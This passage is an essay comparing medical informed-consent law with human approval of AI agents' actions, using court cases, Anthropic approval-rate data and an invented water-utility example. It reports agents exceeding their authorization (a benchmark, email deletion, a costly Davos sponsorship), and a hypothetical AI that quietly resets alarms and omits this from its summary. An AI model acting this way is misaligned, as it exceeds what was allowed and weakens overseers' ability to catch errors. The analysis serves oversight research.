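# Medical informed consent as a model for approving AI actions

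## What informed consent requires, and what approving an AI action involves

Informed consent is the rule in medical law and ethics that a doctor may treat an adult only if that person knows what the treatment is and what it may do, and freely agrees to it. Much the same rule governs research on human subjects. There are exceptions for emergencies and for patients who cannot decide, but ordinarily the patient makes the final decision, even though the doctor knows more.

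People who use AI systems are starting to face a similar problem. Some of these systems now propose actions and carry them out if a human approves. As the systems improve, the capability gap, meaning the difference between what the AI and the approver can work out about an action, is likely to grow. For some actions it may come to exceed the gap between a surgeon and a patient. Judges, doctors and philosophers have argued for more than a century about how a person can authorize something she cannot fully evaluate, so the doctrine of informed consent is a natural place to look for help, though it is far from obvious how much of it applies to AI.

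### From permission to informed permission

Consent historically meant only getting the patient's permission before starting treatment, according to LSU Law Center's *Defining Consent*. The case lawyers cite most often for this requirement is *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), from the Court of Appeals of New York. It was not the first such case, and LSU Law Center attributes its fame to how clearly the judge stated the rule.

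Mary Schloendorff came to the hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder. After some weeks the house physician found a lump, and the doctors told her they could not identify it without examining her under ether. By her account, she agreed to the examination but told the house physician that there must be no operation. She repeated this to the night nurse, who assured her that only an examination was planned, and to the physician giving the gas, who answered that this was his only job. While she was unconscious, the surgeons removed a fibroid tumor. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers.

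The doctors denied her story, but the appeal court had to take it as true because the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the wrong was trespass, not merely negligence, because an adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body." She still lost. Cardozo reasoned that the surgeons were not the hospital's servants, so the hospital was not liable for what they did. *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (Lombardo, 2025) draws on records from the hospital's own archive and concludes that her testimony was almost certainly true. Lombardo found that hospital officials knew this and fought the claim under a policy, by then over thirty years old, of denying liability in every malpractice case.

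*Schloendorff* does not require doctors to explain anything. The plaintiff complained that surgeons had operated after she refused, so what anyone had told her about the risks did not matter to her claim.

In 1957, a California court recognized that doctors have a duty to explain procedures to their patients. Martin Salgo, aged 55, had leg cramps and a probable blockage of the aorta, the body's main artery. To find the blockage, a hospital team anesthetized him, passed a needle through his back into the aorta, injected a fluid that shows up on X-rays, and took pictures. He woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralyzed. He, his wife and his son testified that nobody had told him about the procedure beforehand. The doctors disputed this but admitted that they had not explained its details or possible dangers.

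A jury awarded Salgo $250,000, but the appeal court reversed the judgment because of a faulty instruction about inferring negligence from the injury itself. The opinion, *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*, is famous for its guidance for the retrial. Justice Bray wrote that a doctor is liable if he withholds facts "necessary to form the basis of an intelligent consent", and that he may not play down known dangers to get a patient to agree. Bray then qualified this. He reasoned that a full list of remote risks might frighten a nervous patient out of an operation that was quite safe, and that the fear could itself make the operation riskier, so the doctor should have some discretion in discussing risk, consistent with the "full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent." Bray did not explain how a doctor can both use discretion and disclose fully.

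Professor Jay Katz, quoted in LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent*, dated informed consent litigation from this decision because a court appeared for the first time to accept that a doctor could be liable for leaving out important information even though the patient knew what the procedure was. Later courts argued over how much a doctor has to disclose, notably in Robinson's 1972 opinion in *Canterbury v. Spence* and the UK Supreme Court's 2015 *Montgomery* judgment. Research already had its own consent rule in the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners.

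### The five elements

Writers on the subject usually break informed consent into five parts. The labels vary a little (some authors write "competence" for capacity and "comprehension" for understanding), but the content is fairly stable:

- Disclosure: the professional tells the patient what the intervention is and what may come of it.
- Understanding: the patient grasps what she has heard.
- Capacity: she is able to make this particular decision at this time.
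- Voluntariness: she makes it free of other people's control.
- Authorization: she gives the professional permission to go ahead.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, two of the philosophers who built the modern theory, thought this was a good list of what institutions check but a poor definition of informed consent. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), they give the example of a physician who undergoes a procedure she already knows well. Her consent can be fully informed even though nobody discloses anything to her. On their account, disclosure is a means to understanding, and its prominence on the list reflects the concerns of malpractice law. An encyclopedia entry, *Informed Consent*, gives a longer list of seven elements, which adds the professional's recommendation of a plan and splits the final step into deciding in favor of the plan and authorizing it.

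Informed consent requires authorization, and a patient can go along with a treatment without authorizing it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal, for example, has not given permission, and the principal does not need it. Someone who authorizes an act uses her own right or power over the matter to give another person the right to act. Faden and Beauchamp add that she takes on some responsibility for what follows, provided the other person carries the act out responsibly, and that she has to understand that she is doing this. She may authorize one carefully described procedure, or authorize broadly and leave the details to someone else. It makes no difference who thought of the plan. She can even give informed consent to an arrangement in which her doctor makes all the decisions from then on.

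They call this an autonomous authorization, the first of two senses of informed consent. The second sense is institutional. A consent is effective if it satisfies the rules of the hospital or the law, whether or not anyone meaningfully authorized anything. Consent in either sense can exist without the other. A patient who signs a form unread has given an effective consent, but perhaps not an autonomous authorization. In one of their examples, nineteen-year-old Carol thinks hard and agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin. Her authorization is fully autonomous, but it is legally void because the age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one.

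### What it means to approve an AI's action

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking steps outside the conversation. It edits a file, runs a command or sends a message, then checks the result and picks the next step. If a step needs approval, the software waits for a person to say yes before taking it.

This has gone furthest in software development. The AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that people who use Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's original settings, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls purposefully conservative, require the user to approve every file change and operating system command. A long job can involve dozens or hundreds of these decisions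 in a day.

In practice people approve actions in bulk, by approving a plan before the work starts, writing a standing rule that allows a whole class of commands, or turning the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written at least one standing rule, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. People seem to approve more in bulk as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and that more experienced users granted more freedom.

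Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have not required users to approve each step. Instead, a second program, a classifier, checks each step and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, control returns to the user.

The distinction between autonomous and effective consent fits the approval of AI actions fairly well. When a user clicks "approve", the software proceeds, whatever the user had in mind or failed to read, so the click is effective by the rules of the system. It may not be an authorization, in the sense of someone knowingly taking responsibility and granting permission. It is also unclear how responsibility is divided. A patient who authorizes an operation shares responsibility with a surgeon who can answer for the surgeon's part. An AI system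 may have no such capacity, in which case more of the responsibility stays with the approver or with the company that built the system.

### Permission and error-catching

Approval can do two different things, and the first is to make an act permissible. For example, a surgeon may make an incision that the patient has agreed to, but it would be assault if she had refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats this as the central role of consent in bioethics, since a substantial intervention on an adult who can decide is generally impermissible without her consent, even if it would help her, her physicians recommend it and other people would benefit. Her decision counts even if she is wrong about medicine. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe the same function as a "permissive gateway", though their subject is people's consent to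 the use of their data, voices and images in AI, not the approval of an AI's actions.

The other main purpose of having a human approve an AI's actions is to catch mistakes, or bad goals on the system's part, before they do damage. How well this works depends on the approver's ability to refuse the right actions.

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many are clicking by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show whether they are, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. When Claude presents users with a whole plan, they reject it 39 percent of the time, so they evidently can push back when a request is worth reading.

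A controlled study by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts. The testers also worked in a dummy environment where nothing of theirs was at risk, so people guarding their own projects may well do better. I would still be surprised if the real refusal rate were high enough to rely on.

 

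The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "protection rationale" for informed consent that is close to error-catching. Consent protects patients from careless or overconfident doctors, on the theory that patients usually know their own good best and care about it most. The entry's objection is that patients are often wrong about medicine, more often than physicians are, and may one day refuse treatments that a highly reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had. The law still protects their right to refuse. A Jehovah's Witness who can decide for himself may refuse a transfusion that would save his life, and the reason for letting him cannot be to protect his health.

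Catching errors and giving permission are separate functions of approval. A surgeon who never errs and wants only the patient's good still needs her permission. If an AI agent never erred, a programmer would not need approval prompts to catch its mistakes. An approver who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones catches no errors, but she may still be the person entitled to refuse. A classifier can take over the checking, but it cannot grant permission on the user's behalf. It acts under the permission she gave when she let the agent run that way, much as a doctor acts under the permission of a patient who has asked the doctor to decide everything.

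Medical consent therefore looks more promising as a model for giving permission than for catching errors, since the doctrine never relied on patients to check their surgeons' work. Even for permission, several of the standard reasons for requiring consent, such as self-ownership and the sense of personal integrity, concern the body and hardly apply to a code repository or a pumping station. The idea that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control applies more readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties it to the patient's dependence on the physician and the gap in knowledge between them, and a person who relies on a much more capable AI faces the same dependence and a similar gap.

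### An invented example: the water utility

In this invented case, a town of 30,000 people takes its drinking water from a river. The manager of its water utility is an engineer with twenty years in the job. She answers to an elected board and has the authority to change how the plant treats and pumps water.

For two years the utility has used an AI system that is far better at chemistry, hydraulics and forecasting than she or anyone on her staff. It reads every sensor in the plant and pipe network. It can operate the dosing equipment and pumps, but only after she approves a change. It also records every proposal she has accepted or refused, and the questions she asked about each.

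The system now proposes a new treatment chemistry and a new pumping schedule. The chemistry replaces the plant's main disinfectant and adds a compound that has performed well in laboratory tests but that no public water supply has used. The schedule moves most pumping to the night, which lowers the pressure in the older eastern mains for a few hours each afternoon. The system forecasts that these changes will cut running costs by a fifth and reduce the unwanted by-products that disinfection leaves in the water.

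The full analysis would take a specialist team months to check. The manager receives a two-page summary with the expected benefits, a list of risks and the system's recommendation. She can approve the change, refuse it, or ask the system for more information. The residents have not heard of the proposal, and neither has a neighboring village that buys its water from the town.

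## The scope of consent: doing something else versus failing to warn

Suppose the manager approves the new chemistry and pumping schedule and later regrets it. She might complain that the system did something she never approved. Or she might accept that it did what she approved but complain that its summary left out a danger that then came about.

Medical law treats these complaints as different wrongs. Every consent has a scope, the set of acts it covers. A doctor who acts outside that scope commits battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without consent, and the patient does not have to show that the doctor was careless. A doctor who does what the patient agreed to but fails to warn her of a risk may be liable for negligence, which is harder to prove. As Robinson explained in *Canterbury*, the patient has to show that the risk came about and caused injury, so she has no claim if she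 recovers well. She also has to show that a prudent person in her position would have refused the treatment after a proper warning.

### The other ear

In *Mohr v. Williams*, decided by the Supreme Court of Minnesota in 1905, a woman consulted an ear specialist about her right ear. He advised an operation to remove a polyp and some diseased bones, and she agreed after discussing it with her family physician. He had also tried to examine her left ear, but something was blocking his view. Once she was unconscious, he looked again and found that the left ear was in worse condition than the right, which was less diseased than he had expected. He operated on the left ear instead.

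The operation was skillful and the court thought it generally beneficial, though the patient said it had greatly impaired her hearing. A jury awarded her $14,322.50. The trial judge thought this excessive and ordered a new trial but refused to give judgment for the surgeon, and the Supreme Court upheld both decisions. Justice Brown saw no reason why doctors, unlike people in other trades, should not have to carry out their contracts as agreed. A patient who weighs the risks and consents has authorized the doctor to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further."

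The surgeon argued that the family physician, who was in the room, had looked at the left ear and raised no objection. Brown answered that the patient had brought the physician to calm her nerves, and that nothing showed he had authority to agree to a different operation. The surgeon also argued that he had meant well and that the ear needed treatment. Brown held that a patient suing for battery does not have to prove bad intent. But he thought the surgeon's good faith and any benefit from the operation should affect how much money she could recover, so a surgeon who helps a patient without her permission has still wronged her but may owe her little.

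Brown allowed a surgeon to extend an authorized operation beyond what the patient had agreed to if he discovered something unexpected during it and leaving it alone would endanger the patient's life or health. This did not help the ear specialist, because he had found the disease by separately examining the left ear, after deciding that the right one did not need the operation. A jury would have to decide whether the left ear needed treatment so urgently that he could not wait.

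The rule on extending an operation makes sense because nobody can consult an unconscious patient. A person who approves an AI's actions is usually awake, so the same rule should give an AI system less freedom than it gives a surgeon. If the water system found a main about to burst while it was changing the pumping schedule, and could not reach the manager in time, it could reasonably close a valve, but it would have to ask her before switching to a cheaper way of dosing the water. Asking will often be slow for a system that works much faster than people do, but that is a weaker reason for not asking than a patient being unconscious.

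Brown's reasoning also suggests that if a doctor's authority comes from the patient's consent, it should end when she withdraws that consent, even partway through a procedure. But a surgeon cannot leave an incision open, so he would presumably have to do whatever it takes to stop safely and nothing more. The manager could face the same problem. By the time she tells the system to stop, the new compound may already be in the pipes, and returning to the old treatment could need a plan of its own. If she wants to be able to withdraw, she should ask which steps she can reverse, and for how long, before she approves.

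Withdrawing consent is also a problem with the standing rules that many Claude Code users write. A patient's consent to an operation ends with the operation, but a standing rule may stay in force long after the user has forgotten it.

### A different operation or an undisclosed risk

Most disputes are less clear than an operation on the wrong ear. In *Cobbs v. Grant*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1972, Ralph Cobbs had surgery for an ulcer in the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. His surgeon, Dr. Grant, performed the operation he had explained to Cobbs, but he had not discussed its inherent risks. Soon after going home, Cobbs began to bleed internally from a severed artery at his spleen, an organ that surgeons injure in about 5 percent of such operations, and Grant had to remove the spleen. Cobbs then developed a new ulcer, lost half his stomach in a third operation,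 and bled again when a suture dissolved too early.

A jury awarded Cobbs $23,800 against Grant. The trial judge had relied on an earlier California case that treated inadequate disclosure as a "technical battery." Justice Mosk disagreed, though he called it a close question on which courts had divided. He thought courts should reserve battery for a doctor who performs a substantially different treatment from the one the patient agreed to, because that doctor has deliberately departed from the consent. Grant had performed the operation Cobbs agreed to, so if he had done anything wrong, it was failing to take reasonable care over what he told Cobbs. The court ordered a new trial because the jury might have relied on a separate theory, that Grant had operated carelessly, without enough evidence to support it.

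Treating a failure to warn as negligence rather than battery helped doctors a good deal, and Mosk was open about the practical consequences. In negligence suits, most courts at the time let a doctor defend himself by showing that other doctors in his community would not have given the warning either. A patient who sued for battery did not need expert evidence about what doctors customarily did and might also win punitive damages, and the doctor's malpractice insurance might not cover the claim.

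Treating a failure to warn as negligence rather than battery sometimes helped the patient. Jerry Canterbury, who was nineteen when he became paralyzed after back surgery, sued roughly two years after he turned twenty-one, the age at which the time limits began to run. In the District of Columbia he had one year to sue for battery and three years to sue for negligence. Robinson held that the claim about disclosure was a negligence claim, so Canterbury had sued in time. But Robinson also wrote that uninformed consent does not give a surgeon authority to operate, which suggests that a failure to warn could be battery as well. He reasoned that the law protects patients from careless nondisclosure as well as from unauthorized surgery, so Canterbury could sue for negligence even though it was too late to sue for battery. Five months later, California distinguished the two claims more clearly.

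### Conditions and substitutes

Patients can attach conditions to their consent. In *Pugsley v. Privette*, a Virginia case from 1980, a patient agreed to an operation on condition that another doctor be present, and her surgeon went ahead without him. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey cited this case for the point that how carefully a surgeon operated is irrelevant to whether he committed battery.

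*Perna* was about who performed the surgery. Thomas Perna needed an operation for kidney stones and, by his account, specifically asked for Dr. Pirozzi, who had treated him before. The consent form authorized Pirozzi and his unnamed "assistants." Pirozzi's medical group shared its patients and decided just before each operation who would perform it. Pirozzi was not on duty that day, and two of his colleagues operated. Neither knew that the form named only Pirozzi. Perna found out when he returned to the hospital with complications. At trial, the jury asked whether there could be malpractice if the wrong doctor had operated but had done so properly.

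Justice Pollock wrote that if Perna was right about the facts, the two surgeons who operated had committed battery. They would owe him at least nominal damages even if they had done him no harm, and he could recover for any injury the operation caused, whether or not they had been careless. Pirozzi, who never touched Perna, would have broken his duty to operate himself, and for that Perna would have to show damage. Pollock added that a group of doctors may tell a patient in advance that any of them might operate, and the patient may agree.

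Some courts require patients to prove harm in a medical battery claim. *Medical Battery (Civil) in California*, a summary by the legal data company Trellis, lists harm among the things a patient must prove there.

In *Walter Starozytnyk et al. v. Dr. Steven M. Reich* (2005), a New Jersey appeals court limited the rule about substitutes. Starozytnyk was reluctant to have spinal surgery and said he agreed only after Dr. Reich promised that the hospital's chief vascular surgeon would do the part involving blood vessels. Reich performed the operation with other assistants. The court assumed that Reich had made the promise but still found that he had not committed battery, because he had permission to operate and did so. It left open whether the assisting doctors might have committed battery, because Starozytnyk had dropped his claims against them. His other claims failed because he could not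 show that the change of assistant had injured him.

This is hard to reconcile with the Virginia decision, since both patients had made another doctor's presence a condition of the surgery. The difference may be that Starozytnyk got a similarly qualified replacement, while the Virginia surgeon operated in the second doctor's absence. But if a patient agreed to surgery only on the condition that a particular doctor be present, it is unclear why an equally good replacement should satisfy that condition. *Ghost Surgery*, a chapter of a legal text on LSU Law Center's site, makes the general point that patients do not think surgeons are interchangeable and are right not to.

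An AI agent can also hand work to a substitute. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website, and asks whether the agent may delegate some of the work to other agents, human or AI. Under the reasoning in *Perna*, the answer depends on what the user agreed to. If the water manager approved a change on the understanding that the utility's own system would make it, and that system passed the whole job to another company's model, that model would be acting without her authorization even if it did the job perfectly. If the utility's system kept control and only used a different forecasting program from the one it had described, the case would look more like Starozytnyk's.

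The surgeons who operated on Perna did not know about the limit on his consent, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey did not excuse them. An AI that receives a task from another AI may also not know the limits that the approver set. It seems right to treat what it does as unauthorized anyway, because otherwise an agent could escape a restriction by delegating the work without mentioning the restriction. Under the American Medical Association rule that Pollock quoted, a surgeon who only assists while a resident operates is no longer the operating surgeon, and the patient has to know this. By analogy, an agent that now supervises other agents should tell the approver.

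The comparison with surgeons is weaker when the substitute is another copy of the same AI model. Unlike two surgeons, two copies with the same instructions and access are nearly interchangeable, so an approver has little reason to care which one does the work. She may care a great deal if the substitute is a different model, or the same model run by a company that will keep her data. She could agree in advance to a list of systems that may do the work, much as a patient of a group practice can agree to a list of doctors.

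### Agents that exceed their authorization

The rule about scope may carry over to AI better than most of medical consent, because an approver can use it without being able to judge the AI's work. The water manager can't check the chemistry, but she can often tell whether the system changed something not in the proposal. The rule is also not specific to the body. Brown took it from ordinary contracts, and people who act on someone else's behalf have similar duties in other areas of law.

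The rule that skill and good results are no defense also matters because the more capable an AI is, the more often it will be able to point out that its unauthorized actions turned out well. If approvers accept this excuse, they will gradually lose their say over what it does.

Researchers have started to measure how often agents exceed their authorization. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her the list but has already archived some messages and deleted others. The deleted emails were only promotions, so she has lost nothing, and a test for harm alone would classify the agent's actions as safe.

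To build a test that would catch it, they collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. For each case, they recorded what the user had asked for, what would count as finishing the task, and which acts would exceed the request. They expanded these cases into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, finance and healthcare. The tasks ran in a simulated environment where the agent was able to take the unauthorized action and something in the situation pushed it to do so. In one task, the user wanted help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent used the user's account to post a reply that included sensitive code.

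The study tested four AI models, each with low and high reasoning effort, in three different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. A separate model judged whether each agent had done any of the listed acts, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6 percent for the worst. It was almost the same, 19.1 percent, among runs in which the agent finished the task, so finishing the task is no sign that an agent stayed within its instructions. Extra reasoning did not lower the rate overall. Agents overstepped a little less often when the unauthorized act would directly harm someone's safety or privacy (17.9 percent against 20.8 percent in matched tasks), but the difference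 was not statistically significant. They overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6 percent when someone had planted a malicious instruction.

These figures probably don't show how often agents overstep in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them, but they built their tasks from known failures and added pressure to each. Agents may overstep less often on ordinary errands. On the other hand, their judge counted only the unauthorized acts listed for each task, so it missed any others. The tasks were also limited to five minutes, and agents that work alone for hours have more opportunities to go wrong.

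Agents that asked the user something before finishing exceeded their authorization in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. This gap remained after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But agents may ask more when they are already being careful, in which case making every agent ask would help less. The simulated user was also unusually good at answering, since it always replied and it refused anything outside the task. Most of the real testers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous command through, so an agent's questions protect real users much less if they don't read them.

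### What did the approver authorize?

The benchmark shows that people can apply a rule about scope fairly consistently once someone has listed which acts fall outside the scope. Zhang and colleagues could write such a list because each of their original cases involved an agent that had already overstepped. An approver looking at a new proposal has no such list, and writing one is harder than it may seem because any act can be truthfully described in many ways.

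In *Mohr v. Williams*, a surgeon operated on a patient's left ear when she had consented to surgery on her right. His act could also be described as operating on a diseased ear, or as performing the kind of operation she had requested, but only the description that mentions the left ear puts it outside her consent. It is easy to choose that description because everyone can see why it matters which ear a surgeon cuts.

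The distinction was harder to draw in *Bang v. Charles T. Miller Hospital*, a 1958 Minnesota case. A patient had agreed to a prostate operation without knowing that it involved tying off his sperm ducts. In one sense the surgeon did exactly what the patient had approved. The Supreme Court of California nevertheless listed the case among clear examples of battery. Mosk distinguished consequences that are an integral part of a procedure from those that are only known risks of it. Tying off the ducts was part of the operation, so the patient needed to agree to it, whereas Cobbs's spleen injury was only a possibility.

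Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a similar problem with an AI agent. According to a *New York Times* report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao thinks the agent had authority to arrange access but not to commit Heyneman to the sponsorship. Yao admits, however, that if a user authorizes broad outreach, the language of authorization "can then point both ways", since buying a sponsorship is one way to get into Davos. Yao therefore proposes checking whether the agent ever asked the user to approve that step.

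The water utility shows why this may not be enough. The lower afternoon pressure in the eastern mains would set off the alarms there, so the system resets them to sound only at a still lower pressure. The two-page summary does not mention this. By resetting the alarms, the system was carrying out the pumping schedule that the manager approved and preventing false alarms, but it was also making it harder for her staff to notice a burst main in the oldest part of the network. Whether she authorized the reset depends on which of these descriptions she should have been given.

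Mosk's distinction puts the alarms on the side of battery, since the reset is a definite part of the plan and not something that might go wrong. But the plan also has thousands of other definite parts, such as opening particular valves at particular times, and the system didn't ask her to approve most of those either. Nobody thinks she has to approve every valve opening. To explain why the alarms are different, we have to say they matter more to her decision, because they are how she would find out that the schedule was failing. Courts make a similar judgment under *Canterbury* when they decide which risks a doctor has to disclose. So an approver can apply a rule about scope without judging whether an act was wise, but not without judging which features of the act are important.

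Short consent forms can work in medicine because surgeons and patients usually share an idea of what an operation includes. Perna's form needed only a few words to describe the removal of a stone from his right kidney. There is no such shared understanding of a treatment that no public water supply has used, and the capability gap makes the problem worse. The system can accurately describe its plan in far more ways than the manager can, and it writes the summary. Even without any intent to deceive, it might leave out the alarms just to fit a long analysis into two pages.

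The manager can protect herself to some extent by setting conditions, as a patient does when she insists on a particular surgeon. For example, she could require separate approval for any change to alarms, records or access to the controls, whatever the reason. She does not need to understand hydraulics to set this condition. It would have caught the alarm reset, but it will not catch changes she did not think to list.

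She could also tell the system to ask whenever it is unsure whether something falls within her approval. This is likely to help, though if it asks too often she may start approving without reading. The system could predict from her past decisions which changes she would want to hear about, which seems a good way to decide what to ask. But it would be a mistake to let it skip the question when it predicts she would agree. The ear specialist had some reason to think his patient would want the worse ear treated, and the court did not accept this as a substitute for asking her.

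## Which risks must be disclosed: the reasonable-patient standard

The alarm reset was a definite part of the water system's plan, but the plan also carries risks that may not happen. The new compound might loosen scale inside old pipes, or dirty groundwater might seep into the eastern mains while the pressure is low. The system's full analysis may cover hundreds of such possibilities, so its two-page summary has to leave most of them out.

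Doctors can't explain every risk of an operation, so most courts use one of two rules to decide which risks they must disclose. Under the professional standard, a doctor must disclose what responsible doctors customarily disclose. Under the reasonable-patient standard, a doctor must disclose every material risk, meaning any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant.

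### The case for leaving the choice to doctors

The professional standard is the older rule, known to English lawyers as the *Bolam* test. In the 1957 case that gave the test its name, the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors do something else. In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied this test to warnings and ruled against a patient who had become severely disabled after a spinal operation that carried a 1 to 2 percent risk of damaging the spinal column and nerve roots.

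Lord Diplock gave the fullest defense of the rule. The UK Supreme Court quoted his defense in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) before rejecting it. He thought that warnings themselves affect patients, so deciding what to say takes as much medical skill as deciding how to operate. He argued that if a patient has not asked about risks, telling her about them can only put her off a treatment that the doctor believes she needs. He conceded that a judge in the patient's place would want to know everything, but said that the judge would ask and the doctor would answer.

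This argument has some merit, because if 99 patients in 100 do well after an operation and many would refuse it for fear of being the hundredth, silence might leave more people healthy. But it assumes that the doctor knows what the patient needs. Lord Scarman, who disagreed with Diplock about the test, pointed out that patients have aims besides health and may not mention them. One patient may care more about how long she lives and another about how well, and medical training does not equip a doctor to decide which of them is right.

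The professional standard also has a practical advantage, because doctors can find out what their colleagues do more easily than they can guess what a jury will think. A column in MDedge's *Law & Medicine* defends it for this reason. The column complains that under the reasonable-patient standard, a patient needs no medical expert to show what the doctor should have said and can just tell the jury that a reasonable patient would have wanted an exhaustive discussion. Kohn (2024) considers the need for experts a drawback of the professional standard, because it makes lawsuits more expensive. Her more serious objection is that the standard does not fit the main purpose of requiring consent, which is to let patients decide for themselves.

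### Canterbury v. Spence

In December 1958, Jerry Canterbury, a clerk-typist at the FBI, began to have severe pain between his shoulder blades. A neurosurgeon, Dr. Spence, suspected a ruptured disc and told him he would need a laminectomy, an operation that removes the back part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not object or ask what it involved. His mother, a widow with little money who lived in West Virginia, called Spence to ask whether the operation was serious. "Not anymore than any other operation," he answered, and told her she did not need to come to Washington. She came anyway, but arrived after the surgery and signed a consent form then.

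The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed while trying to urinate with nobody there to help him. Within hours he could not move his legs. A second operation helped somewhat, but at the trial nine years later he still needed crutches and was incontinent.

Spence testified that about 1 percent of laminectomies lead to paralysis even without an injury such as a fall. He called this "a very slight possibility" and thought it bad practice to mention it, because many patients would refuse surgery that would help them and worry might spoil the result for others. It was never clear what had paralyzed Canterbury. Spence blamed the swollen spinal cord he had found during the operation. But his report from the time suggested that he might have sewn the wound too tightly, and the fall was another possible cause. The trial judge ended the case without letting the jury decide it, but the appeal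 court ordered a new trial.

Robinson rejected the professional standard, which most American courts then used, partly because he doubted that doctors had a real custom about warnings. He suspected that expert witnesses were giving their personal opinions, and that courts might mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of not warning patients. His deeper objection was that the rule let doctors decide how much patients were entitled to know. It takes medical training to estimate the chance of paralysis, but not to see that a nineteen-year-old with back pain might care about it. So a patient would still usually need experts to show what the risks were, but a jury could decide without them whether a risk was material. This helped patients a good deal, because doctors were often unwilling to testify against other doctors.

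A doctor must also describe the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. He may leave out dangers that most people know about, such as infection, and any that the patient already knows. He has to volunteer the rest, because a patient may be too confused, frightened or intimidated to ask, and few patients would know what to ask. Robinson also rejected the view that a doctor need only mention risks serious enough to make the patient refuse, because two risks that she would accept separately might together change her mind.

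Whether a risk is material depends on how likely it is and how bad the harm would be. Robinson listed cases in which courts had required doctors to disclose a 3 percent chance of death, paralysis or other injury, and a 1 percent chance of hearing loss. He contrasted these with cases in which doctors were not liable for failing to disclose a 1 in 800,000 chance of a blood disease, a 1 in 250 to 1 in 500 chance of a perforated esophagus, and a 1.5 percent chance of losing an eye. It is hard to see why a patient would care less about losing an eye than about hearing loss. But the list does not supply a threshold, because those courts were not all using his test and a doctor can win for other reasons.

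### How American states divide

The Supreme Court of California adopted much the same test in *Cobbs v. Grant*. According to *Geographic Variation in Informed Consent Law* (2015), a schism followed, as courts in most states considered these decisions and either accepted or rejected the move away from the professional standard. Law-school slides by Pope show more than twenty states on each side, and perhaps one that goes by what the individual patient would want to know. Wisconsin used the reasonable-patient standard until its legislature replaced it with a reasonable-physician standard in response to the case discussed in the MDedge column.

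The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars whose *Restatements* summarize American common law, has not chosen between the two standards. Its members approved a final draft on medical malpractice in 2024, according to the institute's *Restatement of the Law Third* project page, and the section on informed consent sets out both.

The professional standard would be hard to apply to AI approvals because it depends on a profession. Doctors train in different places, compete with each other and sometimes disagree in court. No comparable profession exists for the water system. Its developer could write a policy on what summaries should include, and other developers might copy it, but then the companies that build these systems would decide how much approvers are told. Robinson made the same objection to letting doctors decide how much to tell patients.

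### An adviser that can predict what its approver cares about

Robinson wrote that the best rule for a patient would require the doctor to disclose whatever that particular patient would find significant. He rejected it because a doctor can hardly know that, and it would be unfair to hold him liable for guessing wrong. He settled for requiring disclosure of what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, judged by what the doctor knows or should know about that position.

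In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia moved closer to the patient's own view. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at age nine. Nearly forty years later, an eye surgeon, Christopher Rogers, told her that an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore much of its sight. The operation did not help the right eye, and it set off sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation that destroyed the sight in her good eye. This happens about once in 14,000 such operations, perhaps slightly more often after an old injury like hers. Rogers testified that it had not occurred to him to mention the risk.

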